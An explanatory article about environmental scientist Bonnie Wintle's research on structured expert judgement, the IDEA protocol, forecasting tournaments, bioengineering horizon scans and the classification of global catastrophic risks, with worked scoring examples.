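# Bonnie Wintle: from ecology in Melbourne to existential risk and expert judgement research

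## Training in ecology and the problem of unreliable experts

Bonnie Wintle is an Australian environmental scientist who studies how to get reliable judgements from groups of experts. She wrote her doctorate at the University of Melbourne on experts who must make judgements with very little data. She also helped to develop the IDEA protocol, in which people investigate a question, discuss it and estimate again in private before their answers are combined mathematically. She then moved to Cambridge for a postdoctoral post at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which researches threats that could end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation. There she looked for early signs of danger in new technologies. She has since returned to Melbourne, where she is a senior lecturer and has worked on repliCATS, a project that uses the IDEA protocol to judge the credibility of published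 research.

She did most of this work in teams, often with someone else in the lead, so we can't always tell from her name on a paper what she contributed. Readers can also easily confuse her with Brendan Wintle, a professor of conservation ecology at the same university. He too works on decisions under uncertainty, according to *Brendan Wintle (he/him)*, a profile from Melbourne's Quantitative and Applied Ecology Group (QAEco). Papers by "B. C. Wintle" are hers and papers by "B. A. Wintle" are his.

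### From plant ecology to expert judgement

Wintle took her bachelor's degree at the University of Melbourne and her honours at the University of Tasmania, according to her Melbourne staff profile, *Dr Bonnie Wintle*. She majored in plant ecology, according to QAEco's *Bonnie Wintle (she/her)*, and in her biography for The Conversation, a news site where academics write, she mentions some history and philosophy of science alongside environmental science. She has also worked as a cartographer and for a government national parks agency, CSER reports.

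Wintle completed her doctorate in 2013, supervised by Mark Burgman, who worked on environmental risk analysis, and Fiona Fidler, who worked on cognitive psychology. Her thesis drew on both fields to examine expert judgement under severe uncertainty, particularly how to make experts less overconfident. In 2010 the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology (ETH) in Zürich gave her a "best young researcher" award at a conference on environmental decisions, risks and uncertainties.

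Wintle, Burgman and Fidler were already publishing together in 2007, when their letter *How fast should nanotechnology advance?* appeared in *Nature Nanotechnology*. It responded to researchers who wanted to win public acceptance of nanotechnology by teaching people the facts about its risks and benefits. They objected that nobody had those facts yet. The risks and benefits lay in the future, and experts, like everyone else, brought their own values to estimating them.

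### Why ecologists ask experts, and how experts go wrong

Ecologists rely on expert judgement because decisions often have to be made before the data exist. One example is Australia's long dispute with New Zealand over apples, which Wintle wrote about twice. Australia had banned New Zealand apples because of pests and diseases, above all fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees. When New Zealand asked for access in January 1999, Australian officials had no existing figures for how likely imported fruit was to bring in the disease, or how likely the disease was to take hold and spread, so they had to estimate these probabilities.

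The officials published their final analysis in November 2006. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO) report *Australia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples from New Zealand* (2010), they estimated the chances of entry and spread numerically, rated the likely damage in words, and recommended letting the apples in under strict conditions. New Zealand challenged 17 of the conditions at the WTO. A WTO panel appointed seven experts of its own, and in August 2010 it found that the measures against fire blight and two other pests broke the trade rules on risk assessment. Australia appealed without success.

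Wintle and Cleeland (2012), in *Interpreting risk in international trade*, traced the dispute to differences in how the parties interpreted risk. They doubted that science alone could settle it, because values, interests and politics shaped those interpretations. Wintle and Nicholson (2014), in *Exploring Risk Judgments in a Trade Dispute Using Bayesian Networks*, rebuilt several kinds of import risk analysis as Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain quantities by conditional probabilities. A reader can change one judgement, such as the volume of trade, and see how the final risk changes. Wintle and Nicholson granted that a complex simulation like Australia's may be more accurate, but stakeholders cannot see how it works.

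Wintle later led a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), a handbook on evidence and decisions. She and four co-authors advise asking experts to estimate facts and probabilities, but not asking them what to do. Their example is the cane toad. One expert, Froggatt, predicted in 1936 that the toad would be invasive, although people often cite it as a failure of experts. Political and public pressure for its release prevailed over his warning.

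Even on questions of fact, experts make errors that psychologists can predict. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value, it typically contains that value half the time or less. This overconfidence seems to arise partly because people give ranges of about the same width whatever level of confidence they are asked for. Another error is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number they have just seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who began this line of research in the 1970s, showed people a roulette wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then asked what percentage of UN countries are in Africa. Those who saw 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

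Groups have their own problems, mostly involving deference. Junior members keep quiet when they disagree with senior ones. A charismatic speaker can override people who know more. Once a few members have endorsed an answer, others start to doubt their own information and may never mention it.

Much of this evidence comes from outside ecology. The 2022 chapter extends it to conservation largely by analogy, as Wintle and her co-authors see no reason why conservation experts would not share the biases found among experts in other fields. That seems a reasonable assumption, but people in some fields judge well. Weather forecasters are very accurate. In 19,396 observations of betting on horse races, the chances implied by the bettors' wagers matched the horses' real chances almost perfectly. Both groups deal with fairly regular patterns and soon find out whether they were right. Someone who estimates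 the effect of a new pest over several decades has neither advantage. *Redefining expertise and improving ecological judgment* (Burgman, Carr and colleagues, 2011), a review that Wintle did not co-write, calls systematic feedback the most important difference between fields where expertise improves over time and fields where it does not.

To address this problem, the Melbourne researchers favoured structured elicitation, a documented, repeatable procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements where data are lacking. In the Delphi method, one of the earliest such procedures, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers, and then answer again in private. Anonymity lets them disagree with senior colleagues without having to do so in public, and averaging the final answers cancels errors in opposite directions. Some versions also let experts discuss their differences between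 rounds, which clears up disagreements that are only about the meaning of a word.

If everyone errs in the same direction, averaging their estimates gives a precise but wrong answer. Burgman, Carr and colleagues point out that the experts on an environmental problem are often few and have overlapping training. This is one reason they want a wider group of people to take part, including local residents and resource users.

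### Keeping score

To find out whether a procedure helps, researchers have to score the answers. They look partly at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Similarly, if someone gives ten ranges with 80% confidence in each, about eight should contain the true value.

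The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

Some researchers also add the squared error on the opposite outcome, here (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which brings the total to 0.08 and makes the scale run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. For yes-or-no questions, this doubles the score, so someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0.5 instead of 0.25. Both scales appear in the studies that Wintle later worked on, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which scale was used.

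Squaring the errors penalises overconfidence heavily. Suppose that eight out of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 0.8 every time averages 0.16 on the 0–1 scale, while one who said 0.99 every time averages about 0.20, even though both leaned the right way on the same eight events. Skill also involves telling apart events that will happen from those that won't. The first forecaster was perfectly calibrated but could not do this, and someone who could would score close to zero.

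### Does reputation predict accuracy?

An obvious shortcut is to find the best expert and ask that person. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people can identify the best expert. Wintle is the sixth of its nine authors, and Fidler the seventh.

The team ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand between February and December 2010, with 123 participants from fields such as medicine, epidemiology, veterinary science and ecology. Participants described their backgrounds to one another, in some workshops for only about a minute each. They then privately rated how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do on a test, from 0 to 10. The team measured a person's status by the average rating from their peers.

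Participants then answered five to ten factual questions, which the researchers could check against unpublished experiments, regulatory databases and similar sources. For each question, they gave the lowest realistic value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the range contained the truth. Asking for the limits first keeps people from fixing on a best guess and drawing a narrow range around it. Letting them choose their own confidence level avoids requiring 90% ranges, which people estimate badly. Participants answered alone, saw the whole group's answers, discussed them with a facilitator, and answered again alone. In two workshops, half the participants saw the answers but did not discuss them.

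The questions had answers in different units, so the team rescaled each best guess to the spread of the group's answers and took the logarithm of its ratio to the correct answer. A perfect guess scores zero, and one wild guess cannot dominate a person's average.

People agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at 0.85 overall, and in every workshop peers gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. The table shows whether status also predicted accuracy. It gives the correlation between status and error, so a negative number means that higher-status people tended to be more accurate.

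| Workshop | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine, Melbourne | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology, Melbourne | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine, Canberra | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity, Sydney | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
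| Weed ecology, Melbourne | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that status is a poor guide to performance. That conclusion holds up as a warning against picking one eminent adviser, but the results are weaker evidence that status is unrelated to accuracy. Five of the six correlations after discussion are negative, and their average, weighted by group size, is about −0.18. In groups this small, only a large correlation can reach significance. With 20 people it takes about 0.44, which the Sydney group narrowly missed. Five or ten questions also give a noisy measure of one person's accuracy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero, so a modest link between reputation and accuracy could easily exist. In 2015, when he also had results from a US intelligence project, Burgman made a stronger claim than the 2011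 results alone support. He said in *When experts get it spectacularly wrong*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, that experience, publications and status are "no guide to a person's ability to predict or judge an unknown fact".

The study also found that average accuracy improved between the first and second answers in all six workshops. The group's average second answer was generally about as accurate as the best-regarded person's first answer, or more accurate, although in the Sydney workshop that person slightly beat the group. This result matters more in practice than the previous one because, if the average does that well, nobody needs to identify the best judge in advance.

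The cause of the improvement is less clear. Most participants both saw the others' numbers and discussed them, and people who simply move towards the middle of their group tend to get closer to the truth without learning anything about the subject. Some participants probably did learn, though. Several of the most experienced frog biologists improved a great deal after clarifying the questions and considering other opinions, which is why the correlation in that workshop changed sign.

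### Feedback when nobody knows the true answer

If experts become good through feedback, ecologists are at a disadvantage because fieldwork provides so little of it. Surveyors routinely estimate by eye what percentage of a plot a plant covers, but they rarely learn how close they came because the true value is hard to obtain. In *Improving visual estimation through active feedback* (2013), Wintle (the first author), Fidler, P. A. Vesk and J. L. Moore looked for a way around this problem. They started from the observation that the average of a group's estimates tends to be remarkably accurate. If so, surveyors could learn by comparing their own estimates with the group average, without needing the true value.

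In the 2022 chapter, Wintle and her co-authors report that participants' estimates of species abundance improved after they compared the percentage of their ranges that had captured the true value with the confidence they had stated. Someone who claims 80% confidence but finds that only five ranges in ten contained the truth can learn to give wider ranges or claim less confidence. Wintle and her co-authors are more cautious about the effect of seeing other people's anonymous answers, writing only that this "may" improve estimates.

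Surveyors in the field usually lack the true values needed for feedback on hit rates. They can get feedback from the group average instead, but averaging doesn't remove an error the whole team shares. If everyone on a team overestimates plant cover, each new member will learn to overestimate it too.

More than a decade later, Cruickshank, Moles and colleagues (2024) still found no standardised training in estimating cover, and built *COVERater*, a free online tool that teaches it for habitats from alpine heath to coral reefs.

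## The IDEA protocol and the forecasting tournament that tested it

In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate), people answer a question, see and debate one another's answers, and then answer the same question again. They can therefore use the comparison to revise their original answers, whereas a surveyor who compares an estimate of plant cover with the team's average can only apply the lesson to the next plot.

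According to *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (2018), by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, the protocol grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions. The Melbourne researchers spent about ten years testing individual steps, partly in the 2010 workshops, and first tried the whole procedure in a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Wintle is the last of the guide's five authors. The clearest sign of her contribution is that the guide cites a 2012 work with her as first author, along with a 2015 book by Burgman, for the way the protocol asks about probabilities.

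### How the protocol works

The organisers recruit a varied group. Each person researches the question alone and gives a private first estimate. Hemming and colleagues suggest holding back background data until this round is over, to avoid anchoring. A facilitator then shows everyone the group's answers, usually as an anonymous graph, and their reasons.

The group then discusses the answers in person, by teleconference or by email. The facilitator asks people with unusually high or low answers to explain them, asks the group to consider why the opposite might happen, and clears up differences over what the question means. The group does not have to reach agreement, and everyone then makes a second estimate, privately and anonymously. An analyst combines these estimates mathematically.

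To estimate the probability of an event, participants in the protocol answer a three-step question, giving the lowest the probability could realistically be, the highest, and their best guess. To estimate a quantity, such as the number of starfish on a reef, they answer the four-step question from the 2010 workshops, in which they also state how confident they are in their range. The three-step question leaves this out because people find it hard to give a probability about a probability.

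In both versions, forecasters give their bounds before their best guess. This order is meant to keep them from anchoring on the best guess and to make them consider the evidence on both sides first. To set the lower bound, they have to think about the evidence that the event won't happen, and to set the upper bound, the evidence that it will. The words "realistic" and "plausible" discourage useless bounds such as 0 and 1.

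When participants estimate quantities, they choose different confidence levels, so analysts stretch or shrink each range to the same level, often 80%. Suppose someone's best guess is 40, and they are 60% confident that the true value lies between 20 and 70. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60, which gives a range of about 13 to 80. Participants see the adjusted range and can change it in the second round if it doesn't match what they believe.

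Analysts can check a range for a quantity against the true value, but a range for the probability of a one-off event is harder to test. Whether or not the event happens, the outcome can't show that "0.4 to 0.7" was a mistake. The usual defence of such ranges is that thinking about them improves the best guess. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, with Wintle as last author, write in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (2021) that this needs more research.

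The protocol doesn't prescribe a rule for combining the second estimates, but most users take the simple average. Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, an average of 0.50. After discussion they say 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, an average of 0.60. If the event happens, the group's Brier score (on the 0–1 scale) improves from (1 − 0.50)² = 0.25 to (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens from 0.25 to 0.36.

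We can also separate what averaging does from what discussion does. Before the discussion, the five people's own Brier scores average 0.27 if the event happens, so averaging their forecasts gains 0.02. Afterwards their own scores average 0.165 and averaging gains only 0.005. This follows from a general rule:

group's score = average of members' scores − variance of their estimates

Averaging therefore removes less error when discussion has brought people's estimates closer together. Discussion helps the group only if it also moves those estimates towards the truth by enough to offset that loss.

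### Discussion without consensus

IDEA is a modified Delphi method. The original Delphi kept experts from interacting directly and aimed for agreement within a few rounds. Their answers often converge, but not necessarily on a more accurate answer.

IDEA allows direct discussion, which reduces anonymity because people in a room often reveal which estimate is theirs. Keeping the second estimate anonymous limits the pressure to defer.

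The IDEA protocol also doesn't require experts to agree on one answer, so a decision-maker can see how far apart they still are. Meetings that require agreement also let experts share knowledge, but an outsider can't check how they reached their answer, and the group can become overconfident or drift towards extreme positions. In their 2022 chapter, Wintle and colleagues recommend both Delphi and IDEA to conservation decision-makers and warn against forced consensus.

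Discussion can spread errors through a group. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2018) looked for this effect in the tournament forecasts. It found that discussion reduced the forecasters' independence relatively little, and that better group accuracy made up for the loss.

### The IARPA tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the tournament in 2011. Over four years, five university-based teams tried to predict hundreds of political, economic and military events. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most questions had an answer within a year, so the researchers could score the forecasts.

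In the IDEA groups, 150 people answered at least one question in both rounds, and together they covered 155 questions. Some were intelligence analysts and others were self-taught. They worked remotely in groups of about ten, at first by email and later on a website for posting comments and sharing sources. Nobody answered more than 96 questions, and only eight people returned each year.

*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) compares the protocol with a simple average of forecasts and with a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. It reports that IDEA performed well relative to both and was fairly simple to run. Wintle is the fourth of the paper's nine authors.

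In a second analysis, *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (2018), Hanea, McBride and colleagues, again including Wintle, compared each forecaster's average Brier score before and after discussion. Most of those who changed their forecasts moved them towards the actual outcomes.

Hanea and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group of people who answered twice without a discussion in between. People may have improved simply by thinking about a question again or, as in the 2010 workshops, by moving towards the group's average.

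The activity records show that, among people who had answered at least 20 questions, those who posted more comments and who added and viewed more sources had better Brier scores. Hanea and colleagues take this as support for discussion, but the evidence is indirect and weak, because keen participants probably also do more research on their own and might have scored just as well without talking to anyone.

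The researchers measured confidence by the width of people's ranges, with narrower ranges indicating more confidence. Among the 53 people with at least 20 questions, they found little reason to think that narrower ranges went with better forecasts. People gave narrower ranges after discussion. How active someone had been hardly predicted how wide their ranges were, so Hanea and colleagues suspect that the added confidence came from seeing other people's ranges.

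A rival team, the Good Judgment Project, won the tournament. It shared several of IDEA's main ideas, so its win isn't strong evidence against them. It had forecasters discuss questions in a structured way, encouraged them to reconsider, and grouped its best performers together, choosing from many more participants. But it didn't give forecasters formal feedback on their teammates' first estimates, so its win raises the question of whether that step is worth the effort.

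### Should better forecasters count for more?

From the third year, the Melbourne team put the previous year's most accurate people into "super-groups" the same size as the other groups. Members didn't know their group was special. In 2013–14 the super-group had the best average score, and super-groups led in other years too. The 2013–14 lead was not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that people who have forecast well will continue to do so, which would be a reason to give their answers more weight.

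The best-known way to do this is Roger Cooke's Classical Model. Experts answer extra questions, called seed or calibration questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Those who are well calibrated and give informative answers get more weight. Suppose three experts put the chance of an event at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The simple average is 0.57. If their answers to the seed questions give them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted average is 0.64.

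When Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to the 2013–14 super-group, its score improved slightly. The improvement wasn't significant, and they calculated the weights from the same forecasts they scored, which favours the weighted answer.

They were responding to Bolger and Rowe, who had criticised performance weighting in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2015. According to Hanea and colleagues, Bolger and Rowe argued that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure to base weights on. They also wanted evidence that the weights improve answers to the client's questions rather than to the seed questions. They suggested having experts reach a joint judgement through discussion instead.

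Hanea and colleagues shared the concern about evidence. In many real applications nobody learns the true answer for years, so researchers use cross-validation instead, calculating weights from some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. In one such study, weighted answers beat simple averages in 54 of 73 professional elicitations. Hanea and colleagues argued that such tests are far better than none, and that when experts disagree, their record on similar questions is the only reliable guide to whom to believe. They agreed with Bolger and Rowe that discussion is valuable, but disagreed with them about aiming for a joint answer.

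The 54 out of 73 is a good result for weighting, but it doesn't carry over easily to the tournament. Hanea and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that the evidence for performance weights comes from questions about quantities. Analysts need many more seed questions for the probabilities of events, because scores are unstable. Someone who says 0.8 and is perfectly calibrated will still look wrong one time in five. Bolger and Rowe's objection about measurement therefore seems largely right for questions of this kind.

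The 2021 paper therefore tested substitutes for a track record. The researchers gave more weight to people who, for example, reasoned more fully, knew more about the subject or were readier to change their minds. They tried these rules on three datasets, two from IARPA's programme and one from repliCATS. Most of the rules beat the simple average and the median, but most performed very similarly to one another. For quantities, Hemming and her co-authors have since combined IDEA's four-step question with Cooke's weights.

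### A test on the Great Barrier Reef

Several of Wintle's colleagues tested the four-step version on the Great Barrier Reef in 2016, without her. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict 14 measurements, including water temperature, coral bleaching and the density of crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral. They invited 305 people, of whom 76 completed the first round, in which they answered alone, and 58 completed the second. The researchers divided participants at random into eight groups and ran the exercise over five weeks by conference call, email and PDF forms. They could check predictions for only 13 of the measurements, because the authorities changed how they recorded stranded turtles.

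Of the 44 people who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. Some of the largest gains came from correcting misunderstandings. One participant first predicted 60 starfish per two-minute survey tow, then rechecked the data during the discussion and changed the estimate to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

The groups gained less than this suggests, since people typically changed only three of their best guesses. Hemming and colleagues used the same logarithmic measure of error as the 2010 workshops, on which zero is perfect. In the first round, the median individual had an error of 0.042 and the median group 0.032. After discussion, the median group's error was 0.027, so averaging removed about twice as much error as the second round did. Calibration also improved, with the median group's 80% ranges containing the true value 69% of the time before discussion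 and 77% after.

Larger groups don't seem to help much. The average estimate of all 58 people was no better than that of a typical group of five to nine. Years of experience and self-rated expertise didn't predict accuracy, which strengthens the case against picking one eminent adviser. Men were more overconfident than women. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women. But the researchers compared people on about ten characteristics, so this difference could be due to chance.

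This study had no control group either. It would be easy to add one by having half the groups answer twice without seeing or discussing anyone else's answers.

### Estimating risks from AI

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, has used the protocol in two studies of cyberattacks. The pilot is described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. For each estimate, the researchers specified the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The experts started from 25% without AI. They estimated 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven people answered every question, and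 the researchers excluded two participants who had misunderstood the exercise.

The pilot's two discussion groups reached very different estimates. On the fourth of five puzzles, the remaining members of one group went from 40–60% before discussion to 55–60% after it, while those in the other went from 32–35% to 33%. The first group thought that such a model would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that tidy puzzles reveal little about the messy work of real attacks. Discussion narrowed the range of estimates within each group, but neither group heard the other's argument. A pilot with only one of the groups would have found close agreement without showing how much it depended on who took part.

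Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), and nine took part. The experts used the four-step format to estimate how AI would change each part of a ransomware attack on a small company, with a facilitated discussion between rounds. Following *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the experts gave written reasons for their estimates, and the discussion concentrated on the points where they disagreed most. They differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers, than over the chance that each step of an attack would succeed.

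The researchers also had a language model play five imaginary experts. This approach is appealing because few people know both AI and the field at risk, and elicitation is expensive, according to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'. No outcomes are available yet to show which estimates are closer to the truth, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

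## Cambridge: scanning for new technologies and classifying global catastrophes

At Melbourne, Wintle had worked on detecting threats to biodiversity early and spotting new opportunities for conservation. CSER gave her the similar task of looking for early signs of extreme risks from future technologies, and for ways to manage them. William Sutherland, a Cambridge conservation biologist who had organised a yearly search for emerging conservation issues since 2009, directed her work. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded it through a CSER project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk.

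Her papers from 2017 and 2018 list her address as CSER, and by May 2020 it was Melbourne again. After her return, she still described herself in her biography for The Conversation as an active research affiliate of CSER.

### How a horizon scan works

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of new threats and opportunities. According to Wintle's profile at CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities research centre, its aim is to notice trends before they take policymakers by surprise. A scan lists developments worth studying but does not forecast that any of them will happen by a given date.

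In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) scanned for developments in biological engineering, which applies engineering methods to living things, for example by editing genes. Twenty-seven people from the UK and US took part, including academics, people from industry and specialists in security and policy. Each asked colleagues for ideas, then proposed two to five issues that might substantially affect society.

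The organisers wanted issues of similar breadth, because broader issues tend to score higher but are usually well known and too vague to act on. They circulated one topic framed at five scales as an example. Research that could be used for both good and harm was too broad, a single symposium on it was too narrow, and the changing regulation of experiments that give pathogens new abilities was about right.

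Once the organisers had merged duplicates, 70 issues remained. Participants scored each one from 1 to 1,000, without knowing who had proposed it. The score combined how plausible the issue was, how new it was, and how much it might affect society over roughly the next 20 years. People use such scales differently, so the organisers converted the scores:

z = (score − the person's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of that person's scores

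Suppose one participant's scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 400 with a standard deviation of 200. An 850 from the first and a 700 from the second both become z-scores of 1.5, so they count equally.

The issues with the highest average scores went onto a shortlist of 34, along with two that participants rescued from elimination and one late addition. Each participant then investigated three or four of these, generally outside their own expertise, so that two or three people besides the proposer could bring evidence to the discussion. At a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, the group discussed the issues one by one and everyone scored them again in private. The top 20 became the final list after two changes. The group merged two overlapping issues, which made room for the issue ranked 21st, and voted to replace brain–machine interfaces because they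 thought the topic fell outside biological engineering.

These steps closely resemble the IDEA protocol, but the participants judged whether an issue belonged on a list rather than how likely an event was, so their judgements cannot be given Brier scores.

### What the 2017 scan chose

Wintle and colleagues grouped the issues by how soon they might matter. The group for the next five years included a new type of gene drive. A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because more than the usual half of offspring inherit it. Gene drives could suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but they could also spread through an entire species and disrupt food webs. Researchers were therefore working on drives that limit themselves. In a "daisy drive", for example, the parts sit in unlinked places in the genome, so they separate over generations until the drive stops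 working.

The group chose automated tools for designing and testing organisms as an issue for the next five to ten years. They expected AI software to design and analyse experiments, and technicians or robots to do the laboratory work. This would speed up discovery and reduce the specialist skill needed, which would help countries with less biotechnology of their own. Regulators would have to deal with more applications, and more complicated ones.

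For the period more than ten years ahead, they chose platform technologies for fighting pandemics. These are standard systems that researchers can quickly adapt to a new pathogen, instead of developing each test, vaccine or treatment from scratch.

The participants agreed only weakly about the original 70 issues. Their first scores had a Kendall's W of 0.15, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and the median correlation between pairs of participants was 0.11. Wintle and colleagues call this agreement substantial and highly significant. Its statistical significance means only that chance is very unlikely to explain it.

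The averaged ranking is more stable than this suggests. The comparison covered 210 pairs, the number that 21 people make. By the usual formula for the reliability of an average, a second panel of 21 similar people would produce a ranking that correlated with the first panel's at about 0.7. A less similar panel might choose quite differently, and Wintle and colleagues say future scans should include people from elsewhere, particularly China.

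Novelty carries so much weight in a scan that the list is not a ranking of dangers. The group dropped some issues, such as the extreme risks from a few malicious people with better access to the technology, because bioengineers already knew them well. They dropped others as too improbable or too distant, though they grant that those qualities can also make an issue suitable for a scan. These exclusions are awkward for CSER, which studies threats to human survival. A scan can alert it to something new, but it still needs another way to track well-known dangers.

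### The 2020 follow-up

In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with 38 people from six continents, half of whom were new. Wintle, by then in Melbourne, co-authored the paper and helped to recruit the participants. The group used a broader definition of bioengineering, started from 83 issues and again chose 20.

They also added devil's advocates. Two participants had secret instructions to propose more speculative issues, and two others had instructions to argue against the dominant view at the workshop. Four of the nine issues from the first pair reached the final list, which Kemp and colleagues count as a success. The rate for all issues was lower, about one in four, but with only nine issues from the pair, the difference could easily be luck.

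Eleven of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop, which Kemp and colleagues take as a sign that the discussion was effective. However, only 25 of the 38 participants could attend, and those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia were among the absent. Some of the change may have come from a different group doing the second scoring. Even if the discussion changed people's minds, it may not have improved the list.

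The organisers considered asking participants how uncertain they were about each score, but decided against it because they thought experts judge their own uncertainty badly and that asking might encourage overconfidence. Their conclusion is surprising because Wintle, who was on the team, had done her doctorate on reducing overconfidence, and the team said it was using the IDEA protocol, which normally asks for ranges.

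The 2020 list differs substantially from the 2017 one, which Kemp and colleagues attribute mainly to the broader definition, the new participants and three years of new research. Nobody can separate these effects, so the second scan is a weak test of the first.

### Do scans pick the right issues?

Several of the 2017 issues soon became prominent. The list included human genome editing, and in November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genomes he had edited. It also included enhanced photosynthesis, and a 2018 study reported about 20% more plant mass in field conditions. The scan had put platform technologies more than ten years away, but within three years many developers of COVID-19 vaccines had adapted platforms they had built for diseases such as influenza and Ebola. But Kemp and colleagues chose these examples themselves and don't go through all 20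 issues.

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) made a more complete check, going back to the 15 issues chosen in the first conservation scan in 2009. Five of the issues, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

The record of 11 out of 15 looks good, but people who had organised or taken part in the scans did the grading. The score also covers only the chosen issues, so it leaves out any rejected ones that took off and any important developments that nobody proposed. Kemp and colleagues also cite a review of a long-running Delphi study on health, which was accurate on 14 of 18 issues. That is encouraging, but this hit rate also lacks a comparison.

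Kemp and colleagues published every participant's scores, so someone not involved in the scan could fairly easily check whether the 20 issues they chose have mattered more than the ones they dropped.

Scans might also be useful because they inform decisions. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council has used the conservation scans in its planning, and a similar exercise on Antarctic science has guided national investment. Wintle co-wrote the conservation scans for 2016 and 2017. The 2026 edition has 15 issues, including new AI tools, according to BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*.

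*Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* (2018), led by Tommaso Jucker with Wintle as second author, found that some of the questions had still received few reviews after ten years, even though people considered them highly relevant. Many of these were about freshwater ecosystems or whether conservation measures work.

### What different catastrophes have in common

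Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, led *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018). Wintle is the second of its six authors, who also include Sutherland and the astronomer Martin Rees. They looked for what different catastrophes have in common, whereas a horizon scan treats each issue separately. The paper classifies global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill a significant portion of humanity, along three dimensions.

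- **Critical systems affected.** A critical system is one that, if disturbed beyond some limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The paper lists 45 of them in seven groups, which run from physical conditions on Earth through cells and bodies to ecosystems and technology.
- **Global spread mechanisms.** A regional crop failure is not a global catastrophe, so something has to carry the damage around the world. It may travel by air and water, through human networks such as air travel and the internet, or by copying itself, as viruses and computer worms do.
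- **Prevention and mitigation failures.** These are the human reasons why nobody stops the damage. They range from one person's poor judgement to weak institutions and failures of international cooperation.

The table applies the scheme to three threats. The asteroid example comes from the 2018 paper. The other two come from *Written evidence (RSK0063)* by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, which CSER submitted to a UK parliamentary committee.

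| Threat | Critical system | Global spread | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Food supply | Dust cloud that blocks sunlight | No technology to deflect the asteroid |
| Disease outbreak | The human body | Transport and human contact | Slow detection and containment |
| Climate change | Agriculture | Global weather system | Conflicting interests |

In the paper's main example, an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption or a nuclear war could darken the sky for years, and people could starve as crops failed. Asteroid deflection and nuclear disarmament each address only one of these threats, but a way to produce food without sunlight would help in all three cases. Avin and colleagues conclude that such food policies may deserve more attention than they get when researchers study each threat alone.

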